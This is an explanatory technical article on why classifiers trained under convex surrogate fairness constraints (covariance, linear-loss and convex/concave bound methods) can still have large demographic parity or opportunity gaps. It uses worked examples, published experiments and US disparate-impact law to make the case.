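# Why classifiers that satisfy convex fairness constraints can still make unfair decisions

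## Fairness metrics count decisions, training methods use scores

A binary classifier is a rule, usually learned from past cases, that gives each person one of two answers, such as hire or reject, or lend or decline. Research on group fairness compares those answers across groups, such as men and women, and looks for ways to keep the difference small. Many methods build a fairness requirement into training, but most apply it to a number the classifier computes on the way to its answer, rather than to the answer itself. A classifier can therefore meet the requirement exactly and still select one group far more often than the other.

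For a person with features x (such as income or years of experience), the classifier computes a real number f(x), called the score. The decision is "yes" when f(x) is above zero and "no" otherwise, so scores of 0.01 and 10 both lead to a "yes". Training sets the parameters of f, written θ, which in a linear classifier are the weights on the features.

### The parity gap and the opportunity gap

Suppose that everyone belongs to group A or group B. The selection rate of a group is the share of its members who receive a "yes", and the parity gap is the difference between the two rates:

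$$\text{parity gap} = P(f(X)>0 \mid A) - P(f(X)>0 \mid B)$$

If half of group A and 30 percent of group B receive a "yes", the parity gap is 0.20. Demographic parity is the requirement that the gap be zero or, in practice, that its size stay within some tolerance τ. On a sample with n_A people from one group and n_B from the other, the probabilities become counts:

$$\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i \in A} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i)>0\} \;-\; \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i \in B} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i)>0\}$$

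The indicator function 𝟏{f(x) > 0} is 1 when the score is above zero and 0 otherwise. *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints* (Bendekgey and Sudderth, 2021) calls the gap the difference in demographic parity, or DDP, while *On Convexity and Bounds of Fairness-aware Classification* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2019) calls it the risk difference.

Demographic parity takes no account of who qualifies. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, use the example of a loan: anyone who is likely to repay should have the opportunity to get one, whichever group they belong to. The opportunity gap therefore counts only the people whose true label Y is positive:

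$$\text{opportunity gap} = P(f(X)>0 \mid A, Y=1) - P(f(X)>0 \mid B, Y=1)$$

A derivation about the parity gap usually carries over to the opportunity gap if one drops everyone with a negative label and repeats the argument on the people who remain. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) calls this step straightforward. Bendekgey and Sudderth condition on the negative label instead, and note that one can switch. Numerical results do not carry over, because the remaining sample is smaller and the same classifier can have a small gap of one kind and a large gap of the other.

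### Why the count is hard to optimise

The natural training problem is to make as few errors as possible while keeping the parity gap between −τ and τ. Most training algorithms use gradients. They calculate how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the objective, then adjust the parameters to improve it. This fails for counts of decisions, because a tiny change in θ moves every score a little but changes no decision unless a score crosses zero. The gradient of the parity gap is therefore zero almost everywhere. When a score does cross zero, the gap jumps. With 100 people in group A and 50 in group B, one crossing changes the gap by 0.01 if the person is in group A and 0.02 if they are in group B, however small the step in θ. Bendekgey and Sudderth describe gradient-based constrained optimisation as "inapplicable or ineffective" for such constraints.

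The count is also non-convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, so an algorithm that only compares nearby points cannot get stuck at a worse one. The indicator function is not convex. Its value is 0 at score −1 and 1 at score 3, and the line between those two points has a height of 0.5 at score 1, which is below the indicator's value of 1 there.

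Optimising the count directly is possible but has drawbacks. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, describe a line of work that uses mixed-integer programming, a family of search methods for problems with whole-number variables, which scales poorly to large datasets. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (2024) reports that models trained under a constraint on the true metric tended to put many people's scores very close to zero. Such a model has a small parity gap on the training data, but slight perturbations push people across the threshold and undo the parity.

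The usual way out is a surrogate, a function g of the score that replaces the indicator and has no jump. The surrogate gap is the parity gap recomputed with g:

$$\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i \in A} g(f(x_i)) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i \in B} g(f(x_i))$$

A surrogate constraint requires the surrogate gap to stay within a tolerance c during training. A surrogate penalty adds the surrogate gap to the training loss with a weight λ, and a larger λ gives a smaller gap but lower accuracy. According to Bendekgey and Sudderth, for every tolerance c there is some λ at which the solution of the constrained problem also minimises the penalised loss.

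Removing the jump can still leave the problem non-convex, because the gap subtracts one group's average from the other's. If g curves upward for group A, the minus sign makes it curve downward for group B. Only a straight line stays convex when its sign is flipped, which partly explains why g(r) = r, the score itself, became such a popular choice.

### The precedent: surrogates for the classification loss

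Researchers faced the same difficulty with error rates long before anyone worked on fairness. A classifier's error rate is also a count, averaging a 0-1 loss that is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. Minimising it directly is intractable for many kinds of classifier, so training methods often minimise a convex loss instead. If the label y is +1 or −1, the margin m = y·f(x) is positive when the decision is right. Logistic regression, support vector machines and the boosting algorithm AdaBoost each replace the 0-1 loss with a convex function of the margin, which for AdaBoost is the exponential loss exp(−m). If the score f(x) is linear in θ, the average convex loss is convex in θ.

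Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out when this substitution is safe. Take a set of applicants with identical features, 70 percent of whom have a positive label. The best decision for all of them is "yes". If the classifier gives them the score s, their average exponential loss is

$$0.7\,e^{-s} + 0.3\,e^{s}$$

This is lowest at s = ½ ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.42, where it equals about 0.917. A classifier that insists on "no" must choose a score of zero or less, and the best it can then achieve is a loss of 1, at zero. The wrong decision costs strictly more. Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated when this holds for every proportion of positive labels other than exactly one half. For a convex loss with a derivative at zero the check is short: the loss must slope downward there. (Song and colleagues give a more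 general form of this test, which also covers unequal costs for the two kinds of error, and credit it to Scott.)

Calibration leads to an inequality that holds for every classifier and every distribution of the data:

$$\psi(\text{error rate} - \text{lowest possible error rate}) \;\le\; \text{average loss} - \text{lowest possible average loss}$$

Here ψ depends only on the loss. For the exponential loss, ψ(t) = 1 − √(1 − t²), so a classifier whose average exponential loss is within 0.02 of the optimum has an error rate within about 0.20 of the best possible. This bound is weak, but it tightens to about 0.02 when the average loss is within 0.0002 of the optimum, and the excess error goes to zero as the excess loss does. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that no larger ψ would be valid in general.

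The theorem applies only to averages over the whole population and to a classifier that can take any form. Bartlett and colleagues separate the error due to the surrogate from the errors due to a finite sample and to a restricted class of classifiers, and their inequality addresses only the first. Still, the theorem is why training with a logistic loss is widely accepted.

### A loss has to be small, a constraint has to be true

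The same reasoning does not carry over to fairness constraints, even though they contain the same indicator function and are treated the same way. It works for a loss because a loss is only minimised, and its level has no meaning. Multiplying the logistic loss by ten and adding three does not change which classifier minimises it. Both sides of the inequality above measure distance from an optimum, so the units do not matter.

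A fairness constraint sets a limit τ on a quantity such as the parity gap. Whether a classifier's parity gap is at most 0.05, for example, doesn't depend on any other classifier. Replacing the indicator with a surrogate changes the constraint to "the surrogate gap is at most c", which limits a different quantity in different units. Calibration of the loss has no bearing on whether a classifier that meets the surrogate constraint also meets the original one. Wu and colleagues object that the relation between c and τ is unclear, so users have to rerun their experiments until the decisions are acceptable. For penalties, which are minimised, Song and colleagues derive a separate calibration result with conditions on the loss and the penalty together.

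Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 0.01 changes no score's sign, so the decisions and the parity gap stay the same. With g(r) = r, however, the surrogate gap becomes a hundred times smaller. Something similar happens with any g that is continuous and the same for both groups. As the scores shrink towards zero, g(f(x)) approaches g(0) for everyone, so the gap between the two group averages approaches zero. For any positive tolerance c, we can therefore scale down a classifier's scores until it satisfies the surrogate constraint, without changing its parity gap.

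The training loss normally prevents this, because tiny scores give a high logistic or exponential loss. In one illustration in *Fair and Accurate Regression*, however, the convex approximations still led to a minimiser close to the point where all weights are zero. Even when the loss does prevent the collapse, the protection comes from the loss and the data, because the surrogate constraint does not limit the parity gap unless something else fixes the scale of the scores.

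In practice, decisions are what matter, because an applicant with a score of −0.1 is rejected just like one with a score of −10. Legal tests of selection procedures also look at decisions. Under the US four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, with exceptions for small numbers and for differences that are not statistically significant (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC, 2024). Because the rule uses the ratio of the rates and the parity gap is their difference, rates of 50 and 45 percent pass the rule and rates of 20 and 15 percent fail it, though the parity gap is 0.05 in both cases. The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines containing the rule rest on an unconstitutional reading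 of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. That opinion changed neither the statute nor the regulations, as the employment lawyer Christopher Patrick told SHRM, a human-resources association, and private plaintiffs can still sue over disparate impact. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, effective in January 2027, but none appears to have been issued by early December.

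### Relaxation error, sampling error and what it means to certify

Two different errors separate a surrogate gap on the training data from the parity gap among the people whom the classifier will eventually judge. The relaxation error is the parity gap minus the surrogate gap on the same data. It comes entirely from using g in place of the indicator. The sampling error is the difference between a gap measured on a sample and the gap in the population from which the sample came. Taking it as the sample value minus the population value, the pieces add up exactly:

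$$\text{population parity gap} = \text{surrogate gap on the sample} + \text{relaxation error} - \text{sampling error}$$

Suppose training ends with a surrogate gap of 0, a parity gap of 0.15 on the training data and a parity gap of 0.13 in the population. The relaxation error is 0.15 and the sampling error is 0.02. A larger sample would tend to shrink the sampling error, at a rate that statistical theory can bound. It would not systematically reduce the relaxation error, which can persist even with unlimited data. However, the relaxation error on the training data can easily be measured after training by applying the threshold, counting the "yes" decisions in each group and subtracting, which leaves only the sampling error unknown.

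To certify here means to treat a passed surrogate constraint as proof that the parity gap is small, without counting the decisions. A certificate is a passed test that implies a stated limit on the parity gap for every classifier the training method could return. A surrogate can fall short of this demanding standard and still be useful, because reducing the surrogate gap often reduces the parity gap too, but that doesn't guarantee a small parity gap for a particular classifier. Lohaus and colleagues found that for many existing surrogates a model can satisfy the constraint and be "surprisingly unfair". One such classifier is enough to show that satisfying the constraint is not a certificate.

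## The linear surrogate compares average scores

The simplest surrogate is the score itself, g(r) = r. The surrogate gap is then the average score in group A minus the average score in group B, and constraining it forces the two averages to be close. Two popular training methods make this comparison. One starts from a covariance and the other from error rates, but they constrain almost the same quantity.

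### A covariance between group and score

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, wanted to train logistic regression and support vector machines that satisfy rules such as the four-fifths rule. The ratio of selection rates is not a convex function of the weights, so they constrain the covariance between group membership and a person's signed distance from the decision boundary (the surface in feature space where the score is zero). For linear classifiers they take this distance to be the score. Let z_i be 1 for someone in group A and 0 for someone in group B, and let p be the share of people in group A. With N people and a tolerance c, the constraint is

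$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-p)\,f(x_i)\right| \le c$$

Each member of group A enters the sum with the factor 1 − p and each member of group B with the factor −p. There are pN people in group A and (1 − p)N in group B. If μ_A and μ_B are the average scores of the groups, the sum becomes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-p)\,f(x_i) = p(1-p)\,\mu_A - (1-p)p\,\mu_B = p(1-p)\,(\mu_A-\mu_B)$$

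The covariance is therefore the difference in average scores times a constant that depends only on the group sizes. If we replace the score with the decision 𝟏{f(x) > 0}, the same algebra gives p(1 − p) times the parity gap. Lohaus and colleagues derive the constraint by writing the parity gap as a weighted sum of decisions and then replacing the indicator with the score.

Group sizes matter when choosing c, because a tolerance of c on the covariance allows the average scores to differ by up to c/(p(1 − p)), where p is one group's share of the data. This is 4c when the groups are equally large and about 11c when one group makes up 10 percent of the data.

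In a linear classifier, a group's average score is linear in the weights, so the constraint is convex. According to Zafar and colleagues, the constraint adds nothing to the complexity of training. The trained classifier also does not need a person's group as an input, which matters where the law forbids decisions based on group membership.

The same paper has a second version, which minimises the covariance while keeping the training loss within a factor 1 + γ of the best achievable. It is meant for the "business necessity" clause in US discrimination law, under which an employer may justify some disparate impact but must keep it as small as possible. However, the classifier with the smallest covariance does not necessarily have the smallest difference in selection rates.

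### The same average, taken over people with positive labels

Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, start from a general definition. A classifier is ε-fair if its average loss on people with positive labels differs by at most ε between the groups. With the 0-1 loss, this limits the opportunity gap. To get a convex problem, they replace the 0-1 loss in the constraint with the linear loss (1 − y·f(x))/2. For a person with a positive label this is (1 − f(x))/2, and when one group's average is subtracted from the other's, the ones cancel:

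$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left|\mu_A^{+}-\mu_B^{+}\right| \le \varepsilon$$

The plus signs mark averages over people with positive labels. The surrogate gap is half the difference in average scores because the straight line that replaces the indicator is (1 + r)/2 rather than r. Like the indicator, this line equals 0 at a score of −1 and 1 at a score of 1, so the surrogate gap would equal the opportunity gap if every score were −1 or 1. But at a score of 10 the line equals 5.5, so one very confident "yes" counts as much as 5.5 decisions with a score of 1.

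With ε = 0 and a linear classifier, the constraint can be met by changing the data. Suppose that there are two features, and that qualified people average 12 years of experience and a test result of 70 in group A, against 10 years and 65 in group B. Donini and colleagues drop the feature whose averages differ most, here the test result, and subtract a multiple of it from each of the others. The differences are 2 and 5, so the remaining feature becomes experience − 0.4 × test result, which averages −16 among qualified people in both groups. Every remaining feature now has the same average among the qualified people of each group, so every linear classifier trained on the new features has a surrogate gap of zero. The method works with any learning algorithm for linear models, and Donini and colleagues also use it with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to zero.

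The constraint is still linear in the parameters for classifiers built on kernels, which measure how similar a person is to the people in the training data. Standard solvers for support vector machines can handle it.

### Equal averages, unequal selection rates

An example with eight people, four in each group, is enough to show that comparing the groups' average scores can give a different result from comparing their selection rates. The table contains three versions of this example.

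| Version | Group | Scores | Average score | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 0 | 25% |
| Original | B | 1, 1, 1, −3 | 0 | 75% |
| 2 added to every score | A | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 2 added to every score | B | 3, 3, 3, −1 | 2 | 75% |
| Converse | A | 3, 3, −1, −1 | 1 | 50% |
| Converse | B | 1, 1, −3, −3 | −1 | 50% |

In the original version, both groups have an average score of 0, so the surrogate gap is 0 and the classifier meets the constraint at any tolerance, even zero. But one in four people in group A receives a "yes", compared with three in four in group B, a parity gap of −50 percentage points. The averages match because one high score in group A offsets three scores just below the threshold, while one low score in group B offsets three just above it.

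Such a classifier can be an ordinary linear one. Suppose the scores in the original version are the values of a single feature x, and the classifier has the form f(x) = θx + b. Because x has the same average in both groups, the surrogate gap is zero for every θ and b. The constraint therefore excludes no classifier of this form, and training returns the same classifier as it would without the constraint.

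The converse version has equal selection rates but a surrogate gap of 2. If these scores are the values of the feature, a tolerance of zero forces θ to be zero, because any other θ gives the groups different average scores. The constraint therefore rules out a classifier with perfect parity (θ = 1, b = 0) and allows only classifiers that ignore the feature and give everyone the same score.

Zafar and colleagues state that a boundary with equal selection rates will have a covariance of approximately zero if the training set is large enough. The converse version is a counterexample, because its covariance is 0.5 and would stay 0.5 even if each of the eight people were copied a million times. Later in the paper, they write more cautiously that the relation between covariance and selection rates is "only empirically observed", and that a precise mapping is hard to derive because it depends on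 the classifier and the dataset.

### The intercept drops out

Adding 2 to every score in the original version leaves the surrogate gap at 0 but moves the parity gap from −50 to +25 points, so the classifier now favours the other group. This happens with every linear surrogate. If f(x) = h(x) + b, where b is the intercept, then

$$\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i \in A}\big(h(x_i)+b\big)-\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i \in B}\big(h(x_i)+b\big) = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i \in A}h(x_i)-\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i \in B}h(x_i)$$

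because b raises both averages by the same amount. Lohaus and colleagues prove this for both the covariance constraint and Donini's. The intercept determines how many people receive a "yes" in total, and the training loss alone decides its value.

In the eight-person example, the surrogate gap is 0 for every value of b, but the parity gap varies widely. It is 0 when b is −3 or lower, since nobody is above the threshold. As b rises, the parity gap becomes +25 points, then −50, then +25 again, and returns to 0 once b is above 3 and everyone receives a "yes".

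Lohaus and colleagues show the same on a toy dataset of 600 points with two features. They plotted the linear surrogate and the true parity gap over a grid of slopes and intercepts. The parity gap varies with both slope and intercept, but the surrogate varies only with the slope. When they changed the intercept of a classifier trained under the linear constraint, its parity gap changed while the surrogate stayed the same.

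### Small scores and extreme scores

The surrogate gap also depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score by a large enough number brings the gap within any positive tolerance without changing any decision.

Zafar and colleagues describe the score as a distance from the boundary, but they don't divide it by the length of the weight vector, as the geometric distance requires. Dividing would stop the scores from shrinking with the weights, but with a positive tolerance, the set of permitted weights would no longer be convex. In some experiments they set c as a fraction of the covariance of the unconstrained classifier, which gives the tolerance sensible units but doesn't stop the scores from shrinking. A tolerance of exactly zero avoids the problem, since zero divided by 100 is still zero. Donini and colleagues use ε = 0 in their main experiments, though they do so to simplify the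 choice of settings.

Even at a tolerance of zero, a few extreme scores can distort an average. In a group of 1,000 people, raising one person's score by 500 raises the group's average by 0.5. If that average was 0.5 below another group's, this closes the surrogate gap. But the group's selection rate changes by at most 0.001, and not at all if that person was already above the threshold.

A linear classifier has limited ability to do this because its weights apply to everyone, so a change that raises one score by 500 will usually move many others. More flexible classifiers can adjust scores almost one at a time. With a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a person's score is a weighted sum of their similarities to people in the training data. Similarity falls quickly with distance, so changing the weight on one training example mainly affects the scores of people who closely resemble it.

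### When the tolerance had no effect

Lohaus and colleagues tested how much the tolerance matters for such a classifier. They used Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, with people grouped by sex. They trained classifiers with an RBF kernel under the linear constraint on 1,000 people and measured the parity gap and accuracy on another 1,000. They varied the tolerance and β, the weight of a regularisation term that penalises large parameters. A larger β forces simpler decision boundaries.

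In effect, the regularisation parameter β controlled how fair the classifier was, although one would expect β to control accuracy and the tolerance to control fairness. When β was small, changing the tolerance did not change the parity gap. Tightening the tolerance reduced the gap only when β was large.

The paper's explanation is that the linear surrogate is sensitive to extreme scores. A flexible classifier that has to be accurate and meet the constraint can change a few people's scores by a large amount. This greatly improves the surrogate gap while reducing accuracy only slightly, but it changes few decisions. The explanation fits the pattern well, although the experiment measured gaps and accuracy, not individual scores, and used only one dataset and one kind of kernel. In the paper's wider comparison on six datasets, flexible classifiers usually did worse than simple ones under linear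 constraints, but they did somewhat better on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

The Adult result from that comparison is still hard to dismiss. With an RBF kernel and a tolerance of zero, the covariance constraint produced an average linear surrogate gap of only 0.02 on the test data, but the parity gap was 0.20, compared with 0.21 without any constraint.

### A sufficient condition that requires the decisions

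Donini and colleagues knew that the linear surrogate could differ from the opportunity gap, and they give a condition under which it cannot differ by much. Write sign(f(x)) for 1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative, and let the averages run over people with positive labels. If

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{g\in\{A,B\}}\Big|\,\text{average of } \big(\operatorname{sign}(f(x))-f(x)\big)\text{ in group } g\,\Big| \;\le\; \hat\Delta$$

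then the size of the opportunity gap is at most the size of the surrogate gap plus Δ̂. The proof is short. The opportunity gap is half the difference between the groups' average signs. Each average sign equals the average score plus the average of sign(f(x)) − f(x), and the condition limits what those extra terms can add.

We can check the result on the original eight scores by assuming that all eight people have positive labels. The average sign is −0.5 in group A and 0.5 in group B, and both average scores are 0. The smallest Δ̂ that satisfies the condition is therefore ½(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The theorem limits the size of the opportunity gap to at most 0 + 0.5, and its actual size is exactly 0.5. After adding 2 to every score, the smallest Δ̂ is 1.25, while the gap is 0.25. A limit of 1.25 is uninformative because the difference between two rates can never exceed 1.

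Both calculations needed the sign of every score, which is the decision itself. This is the main objection Lohaus and colleagues raise. The left side of the condition is not convex, so a convex training problem cannot include it, and Donini and colleagues check it only after training. By then anyone can compute the gap directly from the decisions, so the bound is no longer needed.

The condition would be more useful if one small Δ̂ held for every classifier that the method could return, because satisfying the constraint would then guarantee that decisions are close to fair. Lohaus and colleagues say it is unclear whether any such family of classifiers exists. Families with a freely adjustable intercept do not qualify, because they include the classifier that gives everyone a score of 0.01. Each of its scores is 0.99 below its sign of 1, so it needs a Δ̂ of 0.99, which again permits almost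 any gap.

The condition can still hold comfortably for particular trained models. Donini and colleagues report values of Δ̂ on the order of 0.01 on all their datasets. Their use of the hinge loss makes such small values plausible. This loss stops rewarding a correct score once it passes 1 or −1, and regularisation discourages scores from growing further. The line (1 + r)/2 is accurate for scores close to these two values.

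### Counting only the shortfall

*Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2016), a second paper by the same group, uses a piecewise linear surrogate. For differences in how often qualified people are wrongly turned down, it replaces the score f(x) with min(0, f(x)) for people with positive labels and with zero for everyone else. Only qualified people below the threshold contribute, each by how far they fall short.

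In the original eight-person example, again with all labels positive, the values are 0, −1, −1, −1 in group A and 0, 0, 0, −3 in group B. Both groups average −0.75 because group B's one large shortfall equals group A's three small ones combined. This surrogate gap is therefore also 0, even though the selection rates are 25 percent in group A and 75 percent in group B.

Unlike the linear surrogate, this one changes with the intercept, but not always in the right direction. If we subtract 2 from every score, one person in group A and nobody in group B receives a "yes", a gap of +25 points in favour of A. The averages are now −2.25 for A and −2 for B, so the surrogate gap is −0.25. Dividing all scores by 100 still divides the surrogate gap by 100.

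The covariance form introduces another discrepancy because it averages over whole groups, counting people with negative labels as zeros. Suppose 60 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B have positive labels, and the people with positive labels have the same distribution of scores in both groups, with an average shortfall of 0.5. The whole-group averages are then −0.30 and −0.15, so the constraint measures a difference even though the opportunity gap is zero. Lohaus and colleagues remove this problem in their restatement of the method by averaging only over people with positive labels.

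The bend also makes the constraint non-convex, since subtracting one group's average from the other's flips one of the two curves. Zafar and colleagues solve the resulting "convex-concave" problem with a heuristic that isn't guaranteed to find the best solution. On their toy dataset, Lohaus and colleagues found that this surrogate follows the parity gap more closely than the linear one but is still far from it. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* repeats the comparison on a similar dataset, with the same outcome.

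### Why the linear surrogate has survived

One reason to use the linear surrogate is that standard software can quickly find a global optimum of a convex problem with a linear constraint. Donini's preprocessing removes even that constraint.

Simple models have also often given good results. Zafar and colleagues trained logistic regression and support vector machines on Adult, with 45,222 people, and Bank, with 41,188 bank clients. The task in Bank is to predict who will open a term deposit, and the groups are defined by age. As they lowered the covariance threshold, the ratio of selection rates on the training data rose, reaching about 100 percent at a covariance of zero. Kamiran and Calders's preferential sampling, which changes the training data instead, never reached 80 percent on the test data.

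Donini and colleagues tested their linear method on five datasets. With group membership among the features, adding the constraint to a linear support vector machine lowered the opportunity gap from 0.14 to 0.01 on Adult and from 0.44 to 0.05 on Drug, a dataset about drug use. Accuracy fell by 4 points on Adult and 2 on Drug. Most of the improvement came from the constraint, though the way they chose settings such as the strength of regularisation may have contributed. Among all settings with at least 90 percent of the best accuracy, they took the one with the smallest measured opportunity gap. An unconstrained support vector machine chosen by the same rule still had gaps of 0.13 on Adult and 0.41 on Drug.

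Equal averages are enough when the score distributions of the two groups have the same shape and differ only by a shift. Removing the difference in averages then makes the distributions identical, so the selection rates are equal at every threshold. In a synthetic experiment by Donini and colleagues, the scores of qualified people in the two groups had very similar distributions after training under the constraint, which they attributed to the simplicity of the data. Including group membership as a feature also helps, because a linear classifier can then shift all of one group's scores up or down. Without that feature, the opportunity gap on Drug under the constraint was 0.10 instead of 0.05. Lohaus and colleagues left group membership out of the features in their experiments, and in their main results they chose settings by accuracy alone. Both choices made their tests harder for the linear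 surrogate.

The argument fails when one group's scores are more spread out than the other's. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores with an average of −1, and the standard deviation is 1 in group A and 2 in group B. The surrogate gap is zero, but about 16 percent of group A and 31 percent of group B are above the threshold.

New methods still use the linear surrogate. In *Online augmented plug-in inference for multi-group fair prediction*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) train classifiers on a stream of data with a penalty on differences in average scores, for any number of groups. They choose this penalty because it is tractable, but note that equal average scores "do not imply equal threshold decision rates" and that reducing the penalty does not guarantee a smaller gap in decisions. Their theorems concern the uncertainty of the classifier's coefficients, and they measure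 the gap in decisions separately. Their method also covers linear regression, where the prediction is the final output, with no threshold. Comparing averages is exact in that case if fairness means equal average predictions.

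## Convex upper and concave lower bounds: a guarantee that is almost never usable

A training method that uses a single surrogate and needs a convex problem can only compare average scores. Wu and colleagues avoid this restriction by using two functions, one to bound the parity gap from above and one from below. Their framework also includes a rule for setting the surrogate tolerances that guarantees the parity gap stays within a chosen limit. But for the surrogates they propose, no classifier can satisfy both halves of the rule at any useful limit.

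Zhang, Wu and Wu (2019) give the proofs in *Fairness-aware Classification*, an earlier version of the paper. They attribute the relaxation error to "estimation errors" and say that, to their knowledge, no earlier work had considered it. Their two small datasets, like the eight-person example, show the linear surrogate failing in both directions. One classifier has a surrogate gap of 0 but a parity gap of 0.25, and the other has a surrogate gap of 0.5 but a parity gap of 0.

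### One function for each direction

The parity gap subtracts group B's selection rate from group A's. Group B's selection rate is 1 minus the share of its members who receive a "no", so if no score is exactly zero,

$$\text{parity gap} = P(f(X)>0 \mid A) + P(f(X)<0 \mid B) - 1$$

Both groups now enter with a plus sign. Replacing the indicator with a convex function κ gives an upper surrogate gap:

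$$U(f) = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i \in A} \kappa(f(x_i)) + \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i \in B} \kappa(-f(x_i)) - 1$$

A sum of convex functions is convex, so for a linear classifier the constraint U(f) ≤ c₁ is convex too. It limits how far the classifier can favour group A. For the other direction, Wu and colleagues put a concave function δ in place of κ. This gives a lower surrogate gap L(f), and the constraint −L(f) ≤ c₂ is again convex. They list three pairs of functions:

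| Pair | κ(t) | δ(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(t + 1, 0) | min(t, 1) |
| Square | (t + 1)² | 1 − (1 − t)² |
| Exponential | exp(t) | 1 − exp(−t) |

In each pair, κ is never below the indicator and δ is never above it, so every classifier's parity gap lies between L(f) and U(f). If we could find a classifier with U at most 0.05 and L at least −0.05, its parity gap would be within 5 percentage points of zero.

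Unlike the linear constraint, these constraints guarantee that any classifier satisfying them has a parity gap within the tolerance. But when the tolerance is small, no classifier satisfies them.

### The most unfair classifiers

The rule for setting c₁ and c₂ starts from the largest parity gap that any classifier could have on the data, which Wu and colleagues call RD⁺. Let p be the share of group A in the population, and η(x) its share among people with features x. The classifier with this gap gives a "yes" to everyone for whom η(x) is at least p, because those features are more common in group A than in group B. The classifier that makes the opposite decision for everyone has the smallest possible gap, RD⁻, which equals −RD⁺.

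If RD⁺ is within the tolerance τ, every classifier is fair and training needs no fairness constraint. Suppose a college admits applicants by grades alone, and 51 percent of men and 48 percent of women have high grades. The four possible rules are to admit everyone, nobody, only those with high grades, or only those with low grades. None has a parity gap larger than 0.03.

Wu and colleagues calculated RD⁺ for Adult and for Dutch, a dataset of 60,420 people from the 2001 Dutch census, grouping people by sex in both. They also made a variant of Adult by shuffling the sex column and reducing every feature to two values. They then trained four classifiers on each dataset without a fairness constraint.

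| Dataset | RD⁺ | Parity gaps of the four classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.967 | 0.316 to 0.447 |
| Dutch | 0.516 | 0.144 to 0.185 |
| Adult, shuffled | 0.046 | 0.000 to 0.001 |

An RD⁺ of 0.967 means that the features in Adult almost reveal a person's sex, at least in the data used to build the rule. This will often be true of real datasets with many features, since few people share exactly the same values. The criterion then can't guarantee fairness, so the constraints have to ensure it.

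### From the surrogate gap to the parity gap

To connect U to the parity gap, Wu and colleagues adapt the theorem of Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe on classification losses. Consider two equally large groups and a set of people with identical features, 70 percent of whom belong to group A. A "yes" for these people contributes 0.7/0.5 − 1 = 0.4 to the parity gap (before we weight the contribution by how common their features are), and a "no" contributes 0.3/0.5 − 1 = −0.4. With the hinge pair, if they all have the score s, they contribute

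$$1.4\max(1+s,\,0) + 0.6\max(1-s,\,0) - 1$$

to U. This is lowest at s = −1, where it equals 0.2. A classifier that insists on a "yes" needs a positive score, and its contribution to U is then more than 1. The "yes" therefore raises the parity gap by 0.8 and U by at least 0.8.

A transfer function ψ summarises this comparison for all possible values of η. Let U_min be the smallest value of U that any classifier can have. If κ is convex with a positive slope at zero, the theorem states that

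$$\psi(\text{parity gap} - \mathrm{RD}^-) \;\le\; U(f) - U_{\min}$$

and a mirror-image inequality links L to RD⁺. Solving both for the parity gap gives an upper and a lower bound:

$$\mathrm{RD}^- + \psi^{-1}\big(U(f)-U_{\min}\big) \;\ge\; \text{parity gap} \;\ge\; \mathrm{RD}^+ - \psi^{-1}\big(L_{\max}-L(f)\big)$$

Here L_max is the largest possible value of L. For the hinge pair, ψ(μ) = μ. For the square pair, the paper's table gives μ², but the definition gives μ²/2 when the groups are the same size, so bounds based on the table would be too tight.

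The inequality has the same form as the one for losses, but it is less useful here because the goal is a parity gap of zero, which is in the middle of its range, rather than the smallest possible value. A classifier close to U_min has a parity gap close to RD⁻, the greatest possible bias towards group B. The theorem therefore gives precise information about extremely unfair classifiers but little about fair ones.

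### The two constraints contradict each other

Neither version of the paper contains the following argument, although it needs little more than the definition of a convex function. Let κ be any convex function that is never below the indicator, and let δ(t) = 1 − κ(−t) be its mirror image. All three pairs have this form. Substituting for δ and subtracting L from U gives

$$U(f)-L(f) = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i \in A}\big[\kappa(f(x_i))+\kappa(-f(x_i))\big] + \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{i \in B}\big[\kappa(f(x_i))+\kappa(-f(x_i))\big] - 2$$

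Because κ is convex, κ(t) + κ(−t) is at least 2κ(0). And κ(0) is at least 1, because κ is at least 1 at every positive score, however small, and a convex function on the whole line has no jumps. Each bracket is therefore at least 2, and so are the two group averages. This leaves

$$U(f) - L(f) \;\ge\; 2 + 2 - 2 = 2$$

A classifier can satisfy both U(f) ≤ c₁ and L(f) ≥ −c₂ only if c₁ + c₂ is at least 2. These constraints guarantee that its parity gap lies between −c₂ and c₁, an interval of width at least 2. Parity gaps always lie between −1 and 1, so the guaranteed interval is at least as wide as the full range of possible values.

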